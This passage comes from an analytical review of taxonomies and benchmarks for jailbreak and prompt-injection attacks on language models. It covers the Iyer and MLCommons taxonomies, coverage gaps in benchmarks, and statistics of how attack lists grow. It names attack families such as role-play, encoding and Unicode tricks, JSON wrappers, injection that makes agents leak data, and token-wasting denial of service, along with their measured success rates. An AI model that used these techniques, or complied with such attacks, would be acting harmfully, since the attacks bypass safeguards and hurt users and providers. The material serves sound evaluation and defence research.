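Four of the six leaves describe how someone generates attacks rather than how the attacks work. A developer would learn more about the attackers' software from splitting them, but little about the weakness to repair. The paper doesn't set a size or any other condition at which a leaf must be split, so the researchers decide when to stop.

### Why the novelty rate is uncertain

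Of the 6,366 mentions, 1,173 are attacks that a paper presents as its own, a novelty rate of 18.4%. Gemini classified each mention. The researchers ran three cross-checks for suspicious cases, such as two papers claiming the same attack, reviewed 76 cases by hand, and corrected 33. The checks would miss false claims that no other paper contradicts, so the researchers treat the number of new attacks as an upper limit.

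The last column of this table divides the number of new attacks by the number of papers that contained any attacks.

| Period | Papers | Mentions | New attacks | Novelty rate | New attacks per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | 42 | 253 | 68 | 26.9% | 1.6 |
| First half of 2024 | 74 | 528 | 101 | 19.1% | 1.4 |
| Second half of 2024 | 120 | 969 | 142 | 14.7% | 1.2 |
| First half of 2025 | 183 | 1,397 | 235 | 16.8% | 1.3 |
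| Second half of 2025 | 182 | 1,446 | 259 | 17.9% | 1.4 |
| First half of 2026 | 259 | 1,752 | 357 | 20.4% | 1.4 |

The rate fell after 2023 and then stayed near 18%, which could mean that the field is maturing and researchers are running out of new ideas. Iyer and colleagues distrust this reading because Gemini tends to miss lesser-known attacks, and new attacks are lesser-known almost by definition. The extraction step could therefore lower the rate and make the field look more mature than it is. They suggest this effect is limited, because the rate has risen since late 2024 and a paper usually describes its own new attack prominently enough for Gemini to detect, but they still call 18% an apparent rate.

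The novelty rate also calls for caution because its denominator includes every mention of an attack, and most mentions are older attacks that a paper discusses or uses for comparison. If researchers started comparing their methods with twice as many older ones, the rate would fall even if they invented as many attacks as before. The number of supposedly new attacks per paper avoids this problem. It has hardly changed since 2024, so the total has grown with the number of papers.

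Most of the attacks marked as new are variants by the taxonomy's own standard. Iyer and colleagues write that about a fifth of newly reported attacks extend the taxonomy, but their counts don't support this. After merging, 1,133 groups were still marked as new, and 41 of the dropped groups had also been. That leaves at least 1,092 new attacks in 401 leaves. At most 401 of them could have been the first in their leaf, so at least 691 joined a leaf that already contained another "new" attack.

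### The matrix of targets and techniques

The hierarchy sorts attacks by how researchers usually discuss them. For the benchmark audit, Iyer and colleagues instead use the matrix, which sorts attacks by the attacker's goal and the defence the attack gets around.

The four rows come from STRIDE, a list of six kinds of threat that software engineers use to find security problems. The researchers dropped two, spoofing and repudiation, as irrelevant to inference-time attacks. The other four became safety bypass (getting forbidden text), system hijacking (making a model take harmful actions), information exfiltration and service disruption. The first two differ in whether the attack succeeds through text or through action, so making a model write malware is a safety bypass, while making it run the malware is system hijacking.

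Each of the six columns corresponds to a defence:

- **Instructional** attacks get around the model's ranking of whose instructions to follow.
- **Persuasion** gets around its safety training by deceiving or pressuring it.
- **Obfuscation** gets around input filters by disguising the text.
- **Cross-modal** attacks use images, audio or video to avoid safety measures designed for text.
- **Indirect injection** hides instructions in outside data, such as a web page that the model reads.
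- **Model internals** attacks exploit the model's architecture or change its internal computations.

The next table shows the number of leaves in each cell. Bold numbers mark the cells that at least one of the three main benchmarks covers, according to the audit.

| Target | Instructional | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Cross-modal | Indirect injection | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
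| Safety bypass | **78** | **108** | **125** | **53** | 0 | 13 |
| System hijacking | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | **45** | 0 |
| Information exfiltration | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | **0** | 13 |
| Service disruption | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

Safety bypass accounts for 377 of the 507 attack types, but its share of published attacks fell from 92% in late 2023 to 74% in early 2026. System hijacking's share rose from 5% to 16% over the same period as researchers turned to AI agents.

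A cell can be empty even when matching attacks have been published. For example, the collection includes altered videos that make a model produce more than 200 times as much text as normal. These would fit the cell for service disruption by cross-modal means, but that cell is empty because the researchers assign whole leaves to cells, and the video attacks are in leaves assigned to neighbouring cells.

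### The benchmark audit

Iyer and colleagues read the documentation of three benchmarks and matched each attack method to a cell. HarmBench's 18 attack methods all aim at safety bypass. They cover four of the six techniques, though the instructional and cross-modal techniques have only two or three methods each. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether instructions in outside data can hijack an agent or make it leak information. Together the three benchmarks cover six of the 24 cells, or 25%. AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT add no cells.

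The paper's own table shows that InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover exactly the same two cells, and that HarmBench shares no cells with either. This contradicts the paper's repeated claim that the three main benchmarks have no cells in common.

One of those cells has no leaves, even though two well-known benchmarks test that attack. InjecAgent alone has 544 cases of data theft through indirect injection. The researchers probably applied different rules to the leaves and the benchmarks. If hidden instructions make an agent email private data to an attacker, the attack would normally count as system hijacking because the agent has taken an action. For the benchmarks, the researchers went by the attacker's goal and counted it as information exfiltration. Their two human reviewers had disagreed over the boundary between these two categories. If the benchmarks were classified by the agent's action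 instead, they would cover five cells.

Iyer and colleagues regard service disruption as the most serious gap. They cite published attacks that make a model use up to 46 times as many tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) while still answering correctly. A benchmark that only checks for harmful text would miss these attacks. They propose measuring cost, response time and accuracy under attack, and show how a benchmark designer could assemble test cases from the papers in a cell.

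The row is not quite empty, because *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang et al., 2024) measures how often an agent still completes the user's task correctly during an attack. The paper notes that this can serve as a measure of resistance to denial of service. Most models lost 10 to 25 percentage points. The attacks weren't designed to disrupt the service, so this is only a partial test, but it contradicts the claim that none of the six benchmarks measures whether a task was done correctly.

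A dedicated benchmark, *BenchOverflow* (Feiglin, Hutnik and Lapid, 2026), also existed before the audit. It tested nine models with nine kinds of ordinary request that lead to excessively long answers, such as demands for a huge number of items or an endless story, and recorded how often each model reached a limit of 5,000 tokens. Iyer and colleagues cite *BenchOverflow* as evidence for their proposed benchmark and place it in the cell for service disruption by instructional means, but they don't count it as covering that cell.

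### Does the result depend on the choice of matrix?

One objection to the audit is that the researchers designed the matrix themselves, and a different matrix would give a different percentage. They acknowledge that the categories and the matrix are design choices rather than natural kinds, but maintain that the gap would remain under any reasonable change. Readers can test this claim using their tables.

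| Change to the audit | Coverage |
|---|---|
| None | 6 of 24 cells (25%) |
| Exclude partly covered cells | 4 of 24 cells (17%) |
| Count leaves instead of cells | 409 of 507 leaves (81%) |
| Exclude cells without leaves | 5 of 19 cells (26%) |
| Add *BenchOverflow* | 7 of 24 cells (29%) |
| Combine information exfiltration with service disruption | 6 of 18 cells (33%) |
| Split safety bypass into two rows by type of harm | 10 of 30 cells (33%) |

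Iyer and colleagues discuss only the first three versions. They reject the count by leaves because it rewards benchmarks for testing what researchers have already studied most. An attack that could run up an enormous bill is just as dangerous if only a few papers describe it. The objection is fair, but counting cells gives the cell with 125 leaves the same weight as a cell with one. Neither number measures how much harm the attacks do, however.

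They also claim that splitting rows or columns can only lower the coverage. The last line of the table is a counterexample, because HarmBench tests many types of harm and would presumably cover four cells in each of the two new rows. Combining rows affects the conclusion more. If information exfiltration and service disruption shared a row, the matrix would no longer have an entirely uncovered row.

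The comparison with Claude, another of the paper's robustness checks, has no bearing on the audit. As the paper notes, people mapped the benchmarks to cells by hand, so Gemini's mistakes couldn't affect the mapping. For the same reason, Claude's agreement with Gemini can't confirm it. The paper reports how often reviewers agreed on the attacks but gives no such figure for the benchmarks.

The 25% figure is therefore of little use on its own. The pattern behind it is more reliable because it appears in the benchmarks' own descriptions and doesn't depend on how the matrix is divided. All six benchmarks test whether a prompt can get harmful text from a model, or whether outside data can turn an agent against its user. None was built to test attacks that waste computing power or interfere directly with a model's activations. A developer could find the first of these gaps with a simple list of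 attack targets. The 507 leaves are more useful for filling the gap, since they point to particular published attacks that a new benchmark could include.

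## The MLCommons jailbreak taxonomy and its rules for when to stop

The industry consortium MLCommons published a much smaller taxonomy in February 2026, with 17 leaves instead of 507. Unlike the larger taxonomy, it has stopping rules, which are conditions stated in advance for when to stop splitting or extending the classes. In the methodology paper that introduces the taxonomy, Maple and colleagues explain that these rules should keep it from growing without limit as people subdivide it to fit marginal cases.

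The taxonomy is also small because it includes only attacks that a user can make with a single text prompt to get around a model's safety rules. It leaves out conversations over several turns, attacks that switch languages, instructions hidden in documents, and attacks on a model's training.

### Six requirements

Maple and colleagues derive six requirements from what a benchmark needs.

| Requirement | What can go wrong without it |
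|---|---|
| Include only single prompts | Jailbreaks get mixed with poisoned training data, and nobody can tell which caused a failure |
| Sort attacks by mechanism first | Encoding and rewording share a harm label, which hides the defence that failed |
| Put each prompt in exactly one leaf | A prompt counts in several classes and inflates the coverage |
| Use one criterion for each split | One level splits by intent and the next by format, so a new attack fits in several places |
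| Give every class examples that can be run | A class is too abstract for anyone to test |
| Cover the main families of attack | The test concentrates on role-play and misses other attacks that cause many real failures |

The one-leaf rule lets a benchmark count each prompt in only one class, so the success rate for one class doesn't include prompts from another. It also means two laboratories should give the same prompt the same label.

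The rule about splits makes this possible. Suppose a taxonomy divided reworded requests into "misspelled", "polite" and "written by a language model". These categories use three different criteria (spelling, tone and author), so a polite, misspelled request from a language model would fit all three. If the only criterion is the size of the unit the attacker changes, the request can go under "characters" or "phrases", depending on where the change was made. Maple and colleagues require every branching point to have a sentence stating its criterion.

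MLCommons compared eight earlier frameworks with the six requirements and found that none met more than three. It judged that its own taxonomy meets all six.

### The four families

The taxonomy has four families, each with two categories, and the 17 leaves lie below these.

| Family | What the attacker does | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Changes the spelling or wording but keeps the meaning | Edits to a single prompt; reusable changes |
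| Encoding abuse | Changes how the text is represented or packaged | Encoding and Unicode tricks; wrappers and schemas |
| Overt carriers | Openly gives the model a reason or an order to drop its rules | Direct overrides; role-play and templates |
| Composition and ordering | Arranges harmless and harmful parts within the prompt | Misleading context; assembly from fragments |

The perturbation family doesn't fully follow the paper's own rules. Maple and colleagues want a prompt's place in the tree to depend only on what someone can observe in the prompt, but they separate the family's first and second categories by how the edits are produced rather than how they work. The first covers edits that a person makes by hand for one prompt, and the second covers changes that software or long trial and error produces for reuse. Both include paraphrasing, so an annotator who saw only the text couldn't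 tell which category a reworded sentence belonged to.

The boundary between families can also be unclear. Replacing letters with lookalike Unicode characters is classed as a character-level edit under perturbation, while other Unicode tricks are classed as encoding abuse. A careful definition could settle such cases, but annotators would have to know it.

### Drafting from the top and testing from the bottom

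The researchers collected attacks by searching four academic databases for work from 2015 to 2025, and added public code repositories and lists kept by practitioners. They classified reusable kinds of attack, such as a template that regularly gets past refusals, rather than individual prompts. An attack that suddenly becomes prominent can enter the taxonomy by a faster route if the working group agrees that it has had substantial press coverage, spread quickly among practitioners, or attracted interest from standards bodies.

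The researchers then built the tree by alternating between two approaches:

1. Working from the top down, they drafted families and categories from existing knowledge of jailbreaks.
2. Working from the bottom up, they placed every collected attack in a leaf. They flagged any attack that fitted several leaves or none, or that made a leaf too broad.
3. They tried to resolve each flagged case by tightening a definition. They split or merged classes only if this failed, and had to state the criterion for any new split.
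4. They placed all the attacks again in the revised tree.
5. They looked for obvious kinds of attack that were still missing and repeated the process.

In step 3, when an attack fits none of the classes well, the researchers first consider whether the definitions are faulty. Threshold-based merging would start a new class for the attack instead.

### The stopping rules in full

MLCommons adapts a general method for building taxonomies that Nickerson and colleagues developed in information systems research. The method starts from a single principle for every division, which for MLCommons is how the attacker manipulates the prompt. It ends when the taxonomy meets a set of objective and subjective conditions.

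The MLCommons version has five objective rules. The researchers stop only when:

1. no attack requires a new top-level branch or a new type of class;
2. no class needs splitting or merging to keep the boundaries clear;
3. no two classes describe the same mechanism;
4. every leaf and every major class above it has at least one real, documented attack;
5. every collected attack fits exactly one leaf.

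The subjective rules require judgment:

- The tree must be a manageable size, neither very deep and narrow nor so flat that it has dozens of leaves side by side.
- People who do red-teaming or design benchmarks must be able to understand the distinctions.
- The tree must cover the attacks known at the time, without overlap between leaves.

The last of these allows an exception for a branch designed for several labels per attack, which is hard to reconcile with the requirement that each attack belong to only one leaf.

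A final check confirms that another round changes nothing, that every leaf has a definition, and that no attack fits only in a catch-all class.

These rules work against each other, as they probably should. Rule 4 limits growth by excluding attacks that exist only in theory, and rule 3 removes duplicates. Rule 2 and the ban on catch-alls can add leaves, because a broad class that mixes mechanisms has to be split. Only the subjective rules limit the total size, and they don't set a maximum.

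The objective rules also depend on judgment. Rule 3 requires a way to decide whether two mechanisms are the same, but the paper doesn't set a similarity threshold or a minimum kappa for that decision. One group might treat two kinds of role-play as the same mechanism while another separates them, so both could follow the rules correctly and stop with different trees.

### Did anyone measure agreement between annotators?

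Maple and colleagues consider results meaningful only if independent annotators agree. They describe a labelling guide with a definition for each leaf, cues for what to include and exclude, and at least one example. However, their requirements, stopping rules and description of the guide don't include a figure for how often two people choose the same leaf.

The benchmark that followed in October 2026 uses the taxonomy unchanged and doesn't give such a figure either. The agreement score of 0.88 in the benchmark paper by Maple and colleagues is for a different task, deciding whether a model's response is unsafe. The claim that annotators can place prompts consistently therefore still needs a published test. With only 17 leaves, a test would take fairly little work. Two people could label a few hundred prompts separately and use kappa to see which leaves they confuse.

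### How a new attack enters the taxonomy

A benchmark stays useful over time only if its classes keep their meaning. Maple and colleagues therefore require that existing classes above the leaves keep their definitions, and that new mechanisms be added as new leaves without reclassifying the attacks already collected.

The researchers' example is an attack that exploits the limit on how much text a model can process, perhaps by pushing earlier instructions out of reach. It changes neither the spelling nor the encoding of the request, so it may not fit an existing leaf. They would first state exactly what is new about it, then look for other attacks that use the same trick. If they found some, they would add a provisional branch, classify the whole collection again, and keep the branch only if it explained something the old tree didn't. Otherwise they would remove it or merge it into an existing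 branch.

This works without relabelling as long as the new branch covers only new attacks, but not when an existing leaf turns out to contain two mechanisms. If "role-play" is split into "fictional characters" and "fictional settings", someone has to assign the old prompts to the new leaves. Until then, the new leaves would have no earlier results, though results for role-play as a whole would still be comparable with earlier years. MLCommons (2026), in its announcement of the methodology, plans periodic reviews of the structure that preserve stability over time, so it will probably have to deal with such splits.

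The search for similar cases keeps one-off curiosities from getting their own leaves, but it also delays the recognition of rare new attacks. A new kind of attack may have only one known example at first. Under these rules, it could be placed in the nearest existing leaf, making that leaf slightly more of a catch-all.

### Three tiers

A class can also belong to the taxonomy without having to be tested in every release. Tier 1 contains the mechanisms that represent the taxonomy in reported benchmark results, and Tiers 2 and 3 contain further mechanisms for research and later expansion. The researchers choose Tier 1 attacks by their place in the taxonomy and the evidence in published and practitioner sources.

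The tiers let the collection of known attacks grow without increasing the resources needed for each benchmark release. But a model's published score may not measure its resistance to attacks in the lower tiers, however dangerous they are.

### Applying the rules to the 507-leaf taxonomy

The taxonomy by Iyer and colleagues makes a good test of these stopping rules because its weaknesses are well documented.

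| Stopping rule | Evidence from the 507-leaf taxonomy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No new branch needed | The researchers dropped 161 attack groups that had no leaf, some of which may not have been attacks | Unclear |
| No split or merge needed | There are 60 catch-all leaves, and the researchers recommend splits | Fails |
| No duplicate classes | Reviewers often hesitated between a broad leaf and a narrower one | Doubtful |
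| A real attack in every leaf | 106 leaves have no attack from the 932 papers | Fails |
| Exactly one leaf per attack | Each attack group has one leaf, but two reviewers agreed on it only 70% of the time | Doubtful |
| Manageable size | A person would have to know 507 definitions | Fails |

A catch-all contains at least ten techniques, so it can't be empty. Together, the two kinds of failure affect up to 166 leaves, about a third of the total. The true number may be lower because the MLCommons rule accepts any documented attack, including those outside the 932 papers.

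Repairing these failures wouldn't necessarily make the taxonomy smaller. Deleting all the empty leaves would leave 401. Iyer and colleagues recommend splitting each of the largest catch-alls into four, and splitting all 60 this way would bring the total to 401 − 60 + 240 = 581. The resulting taxonomy would have more evidence behind it, but also 74 more leaves than the current one. To prevent this growth, a team would have to use the subjective rule about size or decide that many of the subdivisions aren't separate mechanisms.

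The second option would remove a lot. The MLCommons requirement to sort by mechanism would also rule out leaves that describe ways of generating attacks. Those leaves include four of the six largest catch-alls.

The MLCommons taxonomy may fail the same test. Iyer and colleagues found 1,350 groups of jailbreaking attacks. Even if three-quarters of them were outside the taxonomy's scope, its 17 leaves would hold about 20 groups each on average. By Iyer and colleagues' standard of ten techniques, the average leaf would be a catch-all. Maple and colleagues could reply that 20 techniques may share one mechanism, and that a leaf fails only if it mixes several. This defence is reasonable, but it still depends on judging which mechanisms count as the same.

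Iyer and colleagues also had a different goal, which was to make a detailed inventory of published attacks. The stopping rules test whether a taxonomy is fit for repeated measurement, which an inventory doesn't have to be.

### Does the one-leaf rule work on real prompts?

GPT-4 found an average of about six tactics per prompt in the chat logs that WildTeaming used. A single label could record only one. It would probably lose less information than this suggests, because GPT-4 tended to overcount and several tactics can belong to the same MLCommons leaf. For instance, requests for JSON and for CSV would both count as wrappers. Still, many of these prompts would fit more than one leaf.

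Suppose a user asks a model to play a novelist, misspells one sensitive word, and requests the answer as JSON. The prompt could be classified as role-play, a character-level edit or a wrapper. Maple and colleagues would classify it by its dominant mechanism, the main way the harmful request gets past the model's safeguards.

An annotator can't always tell by reading a prompt which tactic makes it work. If a prompt combines misspelling with role-play, the misspelling might get it past a keyword filter on one system, while on a system without a filter the role-play might get the model to comply. The annotator would have to remove each tactic in turn and resend the prompt, and the result could differ between models. The correct leaf would then depend on the target as well as the prompt, so two laboratories could classify the same prompt differently without either making a mistake.

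Maple and colleagues leave composite prompts with no clearly dominant mechanism out of the current taxonomy and reserve them for a later version. These prompts don't go in the composition and ordering family either, because it covers attacks that work through the arrangement of their parts, not every prompt that uses several tricks.

This solution suits a benchmark whose developers write the prompts themselves. MLCommons starts with a plain harmful request and applies one known attack, so it can label the prompt by the attack that produced it. With a chat log, someone would have to infer the mechanism from the text.

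However, leaving out composites removes a kind of prompt that real users write and that automated systems have used successfully. For example, one pair of attacks did as well as AutoRedTeamer's whole library against one model. Leaving them out also makes the fifth stopping rule easier to satisfy, because it excludes attacks that might not fit exactly one leaf. The paper doesn't estimate how many prompts in ordinary chat logs would remain in scope, so it isn't clear how much real jailbreaking the 17 leaves can describe.

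### The October 2026 benchmark

The first full benchmark to use the taxonomy tested eight open-weight models with 264 harmful seed prompts, 24 for each of 11 hazards. Maple and colleagues chose them from about 12,000 public prompts. They kept prompts that had drawn unsafe answers from at least two of 12 models, favoured those that most models had handled safely, and had two people select the clearest.

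MLCommons implemented 12 attacks, with at least one from each of the eight categories. It excluded one attack from the analysis because the automated evaluator couldn't properly judge the responses to it, which left the misleading context category with no attacks. Each attack belongs to one leaf of the taxonomy, so the results cover at most 11 of the 17 leaves.

Attacks raised the overall rate of unsafe responses from 11.08% to 18.65%, but the rate varied widely by category. Role-play and templates drew unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, and wrappers and schemas 32.8%. Encoding tricks, direct overrides and both kinds of perturbation ranged from 12.0% to 14.9%, only slightly above the rate with no attack.

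Grouping the results by the four families would have hidden this pattern. Role-play and direct overrides are both overt carriers, and wrappers and encoding tricks are both encoding abuse, so each of these two families contains a strong category and a weak one. A simple average would give both families a rate near 24%. The eight categories are evidently more useful than the four families for predicting which attacks work.

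The differences may partly reflect the particular attacks chosen. With eleven attacks spread over seven categories, at least three categories had only one each. For each attack, MLCommons also chose the settings that had succeeded most often in trials on three models. Another laboratory could follow the same taxonomy, choose a different encoding attack, and get a different result for the category. The rate for encoding may also be low because some models couldn't decode the request, rather than because they were safer.

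### Errors in the automated evaluator

An ensemble of language models judged the responses. The researchers checked the ensemble against 859 responses labelled by people. Nine reviewers independently labelled 40 of these, and one person labelled the rest. The ensemble missed 16.4% of the unsafe responses and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe.

These error rates can't apply to the benchmark as a whole. If p is the true share of unsafe responses, an evaluator with these errors would report:

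measured rate = (1 − 0.164) × p + 0.379 × (1 − p)

At its false-positive rate on the labelled set, the evaluator would flag 37.9% of responses even if all of them were safe. It flagged only 18.65% of the benchmark's responses under attack, so its false-positive rate there must have been much lower. Researchers therefore can't use the published error rates to correct the benchmark's results. The difference may be because the labelled set had fewer plain refusals, which are easy to judge.

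Maple and colleagues warn against treating the unsafe-response rates as precise. They consider the evaluator stable enough to grade models relative to each other, but acknowledge that its errors may vary between attacks and models. This variation could distort comparisons between attack classes. For example, if the evaluator wrongly flags more answers in JSON than in ordinary prose, wrappers will appear more effective than they are. The methodology paper had called for checking the evaluator separately on each family of attacks, but the benchmark paper gives error rates only for all the attacks together.

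Some of the baselines are also very small. Each hazard had 24 requests, each sent to eight models, for a total of 192 responses. The 1.56% baseline for violent crime therefore comes from only three responses judged unsafe, and a few mistakes by the evaluator could change it severalfold.

### Who may inspect the attacks

MLCommons publishes the taxonomy but doesn't disclose which attacks it used in each category, which requests it paired with them, the finished prompts or the code. It also keeps the evaluator's component models and instructions private.

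One reason is misuse: ready-made jailbreaks would reduce the skill and effort an attacker needs, and nobody can centrally repair an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The other is that developers could train their models to refuse the exact prompts in the test, which would improve their scores even if the models remained vulnerable to other attacks of the same class.

Authorised auditors and trusted researchers can inspect the full evidence, including the prompts, responses, human labels and scores, under controlled conditions. At the time of publication, a member organisation had reviewed the attack implementations. That review is a useful check, though one by an organisation outside the consortium would be more independent.

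The public results also omit each model's score for each attack category, because MLCommons can't yet calculate reliable margins of error for these scores. A reader can see that role-play worked well across the eight models, but not which model was most vulnerable to it.

Other laboratories can use the 17 definitions to build their own tests. Without the attacks, though, they can't check whether MLCommons put each one in the right leaf, or whether a difference between their results and the benchmark's comes from the models or from the choice of attacks within a leaf. Iyer and colleagues released their taxonomy, attack records and classification code. This was less risky because their records describe attacks that other researchers had already published, while MLCommons holds finished prompts that it tuned to succeed.

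## Why automatic taxonomies keep growing, and what that costs

Attackers keep inventing methods, so any taxonomy of attacks should grow somewhat. Automatic taxonomies would probably keep growing even if attackers stopped inventing methods, because of how the software builds them. A longer taxonomy takes more work to check and is harder for another laboratory to reuse.

### Why the lists get longer

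Adding a class takes an automatic system almost no work. A person who proposes one has to define it, defend it to colleagues and remember it later, which discourages marginal proposals. In WildTeaming, GPT-4 could write a new definition of the same trick for every prompt that used it.

Merging by similarity is supposed to remove these duplicates, but even a low error rate could account for much of the list. If 1% of GPT-4's 105,438 definitions were worded so oddly that they fell below the similarity threshold with every existing cluster, each would start its own, giving about 1,050 false clusters. At 5% there would be about 5,270, nearly as many as the 5,688 clusters that *WILDTEAMING at Scale* reports. The real number would be smaller, because some oddly worded definitions would match each other.

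Attackers can also combine tactics. The 5,688 clusters form about 16.2 million pairs and 30.7 billion sets of three. WildTeaming doesn't list combinations as classes, but a library that stores them, like AutoDAN-Turbo's, can keep growing even if nobody invents another basic tactic.

Few of the systems remove old tactics. A tactic that worked on a weak model in 2023 stays on the list after developers have fixed the weakness, and so does one that never worked. Some of the 2026 strategy libraries merge or delete entries, but this is meant to help the attacking model rather than a human reader.

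Researchers may also have some incentive to report a high count. The WildTeaming abstract reports 5.7K clusters of novel tactics, although GPT-4 was also labelling the 35 seed tactics that people had already written down.

### Heaps' law

Linguists have a rule for how a list of distinct items grows as more data arrives. Someone reading a long text meets new words quickly at first and then more slowly, but the new words never quite stop. Heaps' law describes this as:

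V = K·n^β

Here n is the number of words read, V is the number of different words among them, and K and β are constants estimated from the text. For English, β is usually between 0.4 and 0.6. If K is 10 and β is 0.5, the first 10,000 words contain 1,000 different words, and the first 40,000 contain 2,000. When β is below 1, V grows more slowly as n increases, but it has no upper limit.

The same formula can describe attack classes, with n as the number of tactics counted with repeats (mentions) and V as the number of clusters. WildTeaming's counts for its two chat logs, separately and together, allow a rough estimate of β:

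β = ln(V₂ / V₁) / ln(n₂ / n₁)

| Data | Mentions | Clusters | β when the other log is added |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 43,220 | 2,526 | 0.91 |
| WildChat | 62,218 | 3,903 | 0.71 |
| Both | 105,438 | 5,688 | |

The WildTeaming paper does not report β, and the values here are rough estimates calculated from the published counts. Heaps' law assumes that new data resembles the old, but the two logs come from different services. WildChat has 44% more mentions than LMSYS-Chat-1M and 55% more clusters, which would require a β of about 1.2 if they were samples of different sizes from one source. Even so, both estimates in the table are well above the usual range for English words, so the list of tactics was still growing quickly when the data ran out.

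The logs also share about 2,526 + 3,903 − 5,688 = 741 clusters, though the true overlap could be smaller if clustering the logs together also merged some clusters within each log. By these counts, about 71% of the clusters in LMSYS-Chat-1M don't appear in WildChat. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by trapping twice, multiplying the two catches, and dividing by the number of animals caught both times. The same method gives an estimate of 2,526 × 3,903 / 741, or about 13,300 clusters.

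That figure is no more reliable than β. The method assumes that every cluster is equally likely to appear, but common tactics appear far more often than rare ones, so it tends to underestimate the total. False clusters raise the estimate, because an odd wording in one log is unlikely to recur in the other.

### How far the curve can be extended

*The Architecture of Errors* (2026), on the reliability of language models, proposes that the number of named failure modes in a fixed area of use grows only logarithmically. Each doubling of the data would then add the same number of new classes, whereas under Heaps' law each doubling adds more than the last.

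The next table extends both curves from the WildTeaming counts. The ranges come from starting with one log or the other.

| Data | Heaps' law | Logarithmic curve |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 5,688 | 5,688 |
| Twice as many mentions | 9,300–10,700 | 8,000–8,100 |
| Ten times as many | 29,000–46,000 | 13,500–13,900 |

Two points can't show which curve is right, because both curves can pass through them. *The Architecture of Errors* presents logarithmic growth as an assumption to test and acknowledges that existing error taxonomies report only final counts. The missing test is to count the classes found in random subsets of increasing size and plot the results. Anyone with the labelled WildTeaming data could do this without collecting more prompts.

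### The chance that the next tactic is new

For a red team deciding whether to continue, the number of classes still missing may matter less than how often they would turn up. The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking German ciphers, gives the probability that the next item belongs to an unseen class:

P(new) ≈ φ₁ / n

Here φ₁ is the number of classes seen exactly once. The formula works because a mention picked at random from the n, had it arrived last, would have introduced a new class only if no other mention belonged to that class.

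Suppose a red team has 800 mentions in 500 classes, of which 300 appeared once, 120 twice, 60 three times and 20 four times. The chance that the next mention belongs to a new class is about 300 / 800, or 37.5%, so the team has stopped too early.

Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, studies how many new classes a further sample will contain. The problem goes back to the 1940s, when the naturalist Alexander Corbet returned from two years of trapping butterflies in Malaya and asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species a second trip would find. For a second sample no larger than the first, Eriksson supports the Good–Toulmin estimator:

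new classes ≈ rφ₁ − r²φ₂ + r³φ₃ − r⁴φ₄ + …

Here r is the size of the new sample divided by the size of the old one. For another 800 mentions (r = 1), the red team should expect 300 − 120 + 60 − 20 = 220 new classes. For another 2,400 mentions (r = 3), the formula gives −180, which is impossible. The powers of r magnify small random variations in the counts, so the formula is useless for a new sample that large.

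Longer forecasts need an assumption about the shape of the growth curve. If growth follows a power law like Heaps', the share of classes seen exactly once estimates the exponent β. In the example, this share is 300 / 500 = 0.6, which predicts about 650 new classes from another 2,400 mentions.

The same relationship gives a rough estimate for WildTeaming. If β is between 0.71 and 0.91, about 71% to 91% of the 5,688 clusters should contain a single mention. The Good–Turing estimate would then be 4% to 5%, meaning that the existing clusters would cover about 95% of mentions. But with six tactics in an average prompt, the system would still add a new cluster every three or four prompts.

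These formulas usually treat every mention as an independent draw, but tactics occur together in prompts. Eriksson compares such data to packs of trading cards, where the packs are independent but the cards within each pack aren't, and shows that several of the estimates still work if the packs have a limited size. Users also copy jailbreaks, so if 500 people paste the same template, its tactics look well established even though one person wrote it.

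### Using the estimate to decide when to stop

A red team could reasonably stop testing when the chance of finding a new attack class is small, but checking repeatedly whether it has reached that point can make it overconfident. If it decides in advance to test 300 more prompts and none of them contains a new class, it can be about 95% confident that the chance of a new class is below 1%. If it keeps testing until 300 prompts in a row contain no new class, it can't be that confident, because long runs eventually occur by luck.

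*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that allows any number of checks during testing. It imagines a gambler who bets against the claim that the chance of an unseen failure is still above some level. The gambler gains a little money after each test without a new failure and loses much of it after each new failure. If the claim is true, the gambler is unlikely ever to get rich, so a large fortune is evidence that the chance has fallen below that level. On a dataset of real sessions with coding agents, the method gave tighter limits than a Good–Turing estimate corrected for repeated checking.

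The guarantee depends on what counts as new. Li and colleagues allow a fixed taxonomy, a similarity rule, or a practical test that counts a failure as new if the developer's existing repairs wouldn't stop it. The practical test seems best for a red team, since a reworded duplicate wouldn't count as new. They also require that seeing more failures never makes a familiar one count as new. Comparing each prompt with all earlier ones at a fixed threshold meets this requirement, but reclustering the whole collection after each batch may not, because additional data can split an old cluster.

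The basic method also assumes that test inputs are drawn independently from the same distribution as real use. That may be reasonable for ordinary users, but attackers look for whatever the developer missed, so an attack that is rare in testing can become common once somebody publishes it.

### Do the broad families level off?

The evidence that taxonomies keep growing endlessly comes from their lowest level. At the top level, the number of families is small and similar across taxonomies. Giarrusso and colleagues have seven families, the bandit that chose among WildTeaming's tactics led to nine, and MLCommons has four families with eight categories.

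Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, also arrive at seven types. They sorted 34 published methods by what they considered the dominant mechanism:

| Type | What the attacker relies on | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | Probabilities, gradients or other signals from a model | 9 |
| Strategy | Framing and persuasion designed by people | 8 |
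| Language model | Another model that writes and revises prompts | 6 |
| Multi-round | Gradual steering over a conversation | 5 |
| Flaw | A specific weakness, such as poor handling of some languages | 3 |
| Shuffle | Small changes to the order or spacing of the text | 2 |
| Template | Variations on complete, ready-made prompts | 1 |

The agreement on seven is mostly a coincidence. The types based on log-probabilities, language models and templates describe how someone produces a prompt, which Giarrusso and colleagues' families don't cover. Authors also choose the number of families, and a list of about seven is easy to read. A broad family can include almost any new attack, so the top level would look stable even if attackers were inventing new mechanisms.

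A better test is whether classes built from older attacks account for newer ones. *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (2025) runs this test on 32 attack papers published over two years. It uses language models to extract the skills in each attack, then condenses them into a smaller dictionary of basic skills. Combinations of a few earlier skills largely described unseen attacks, and the descriptions improved as the dictionary covered more skills.

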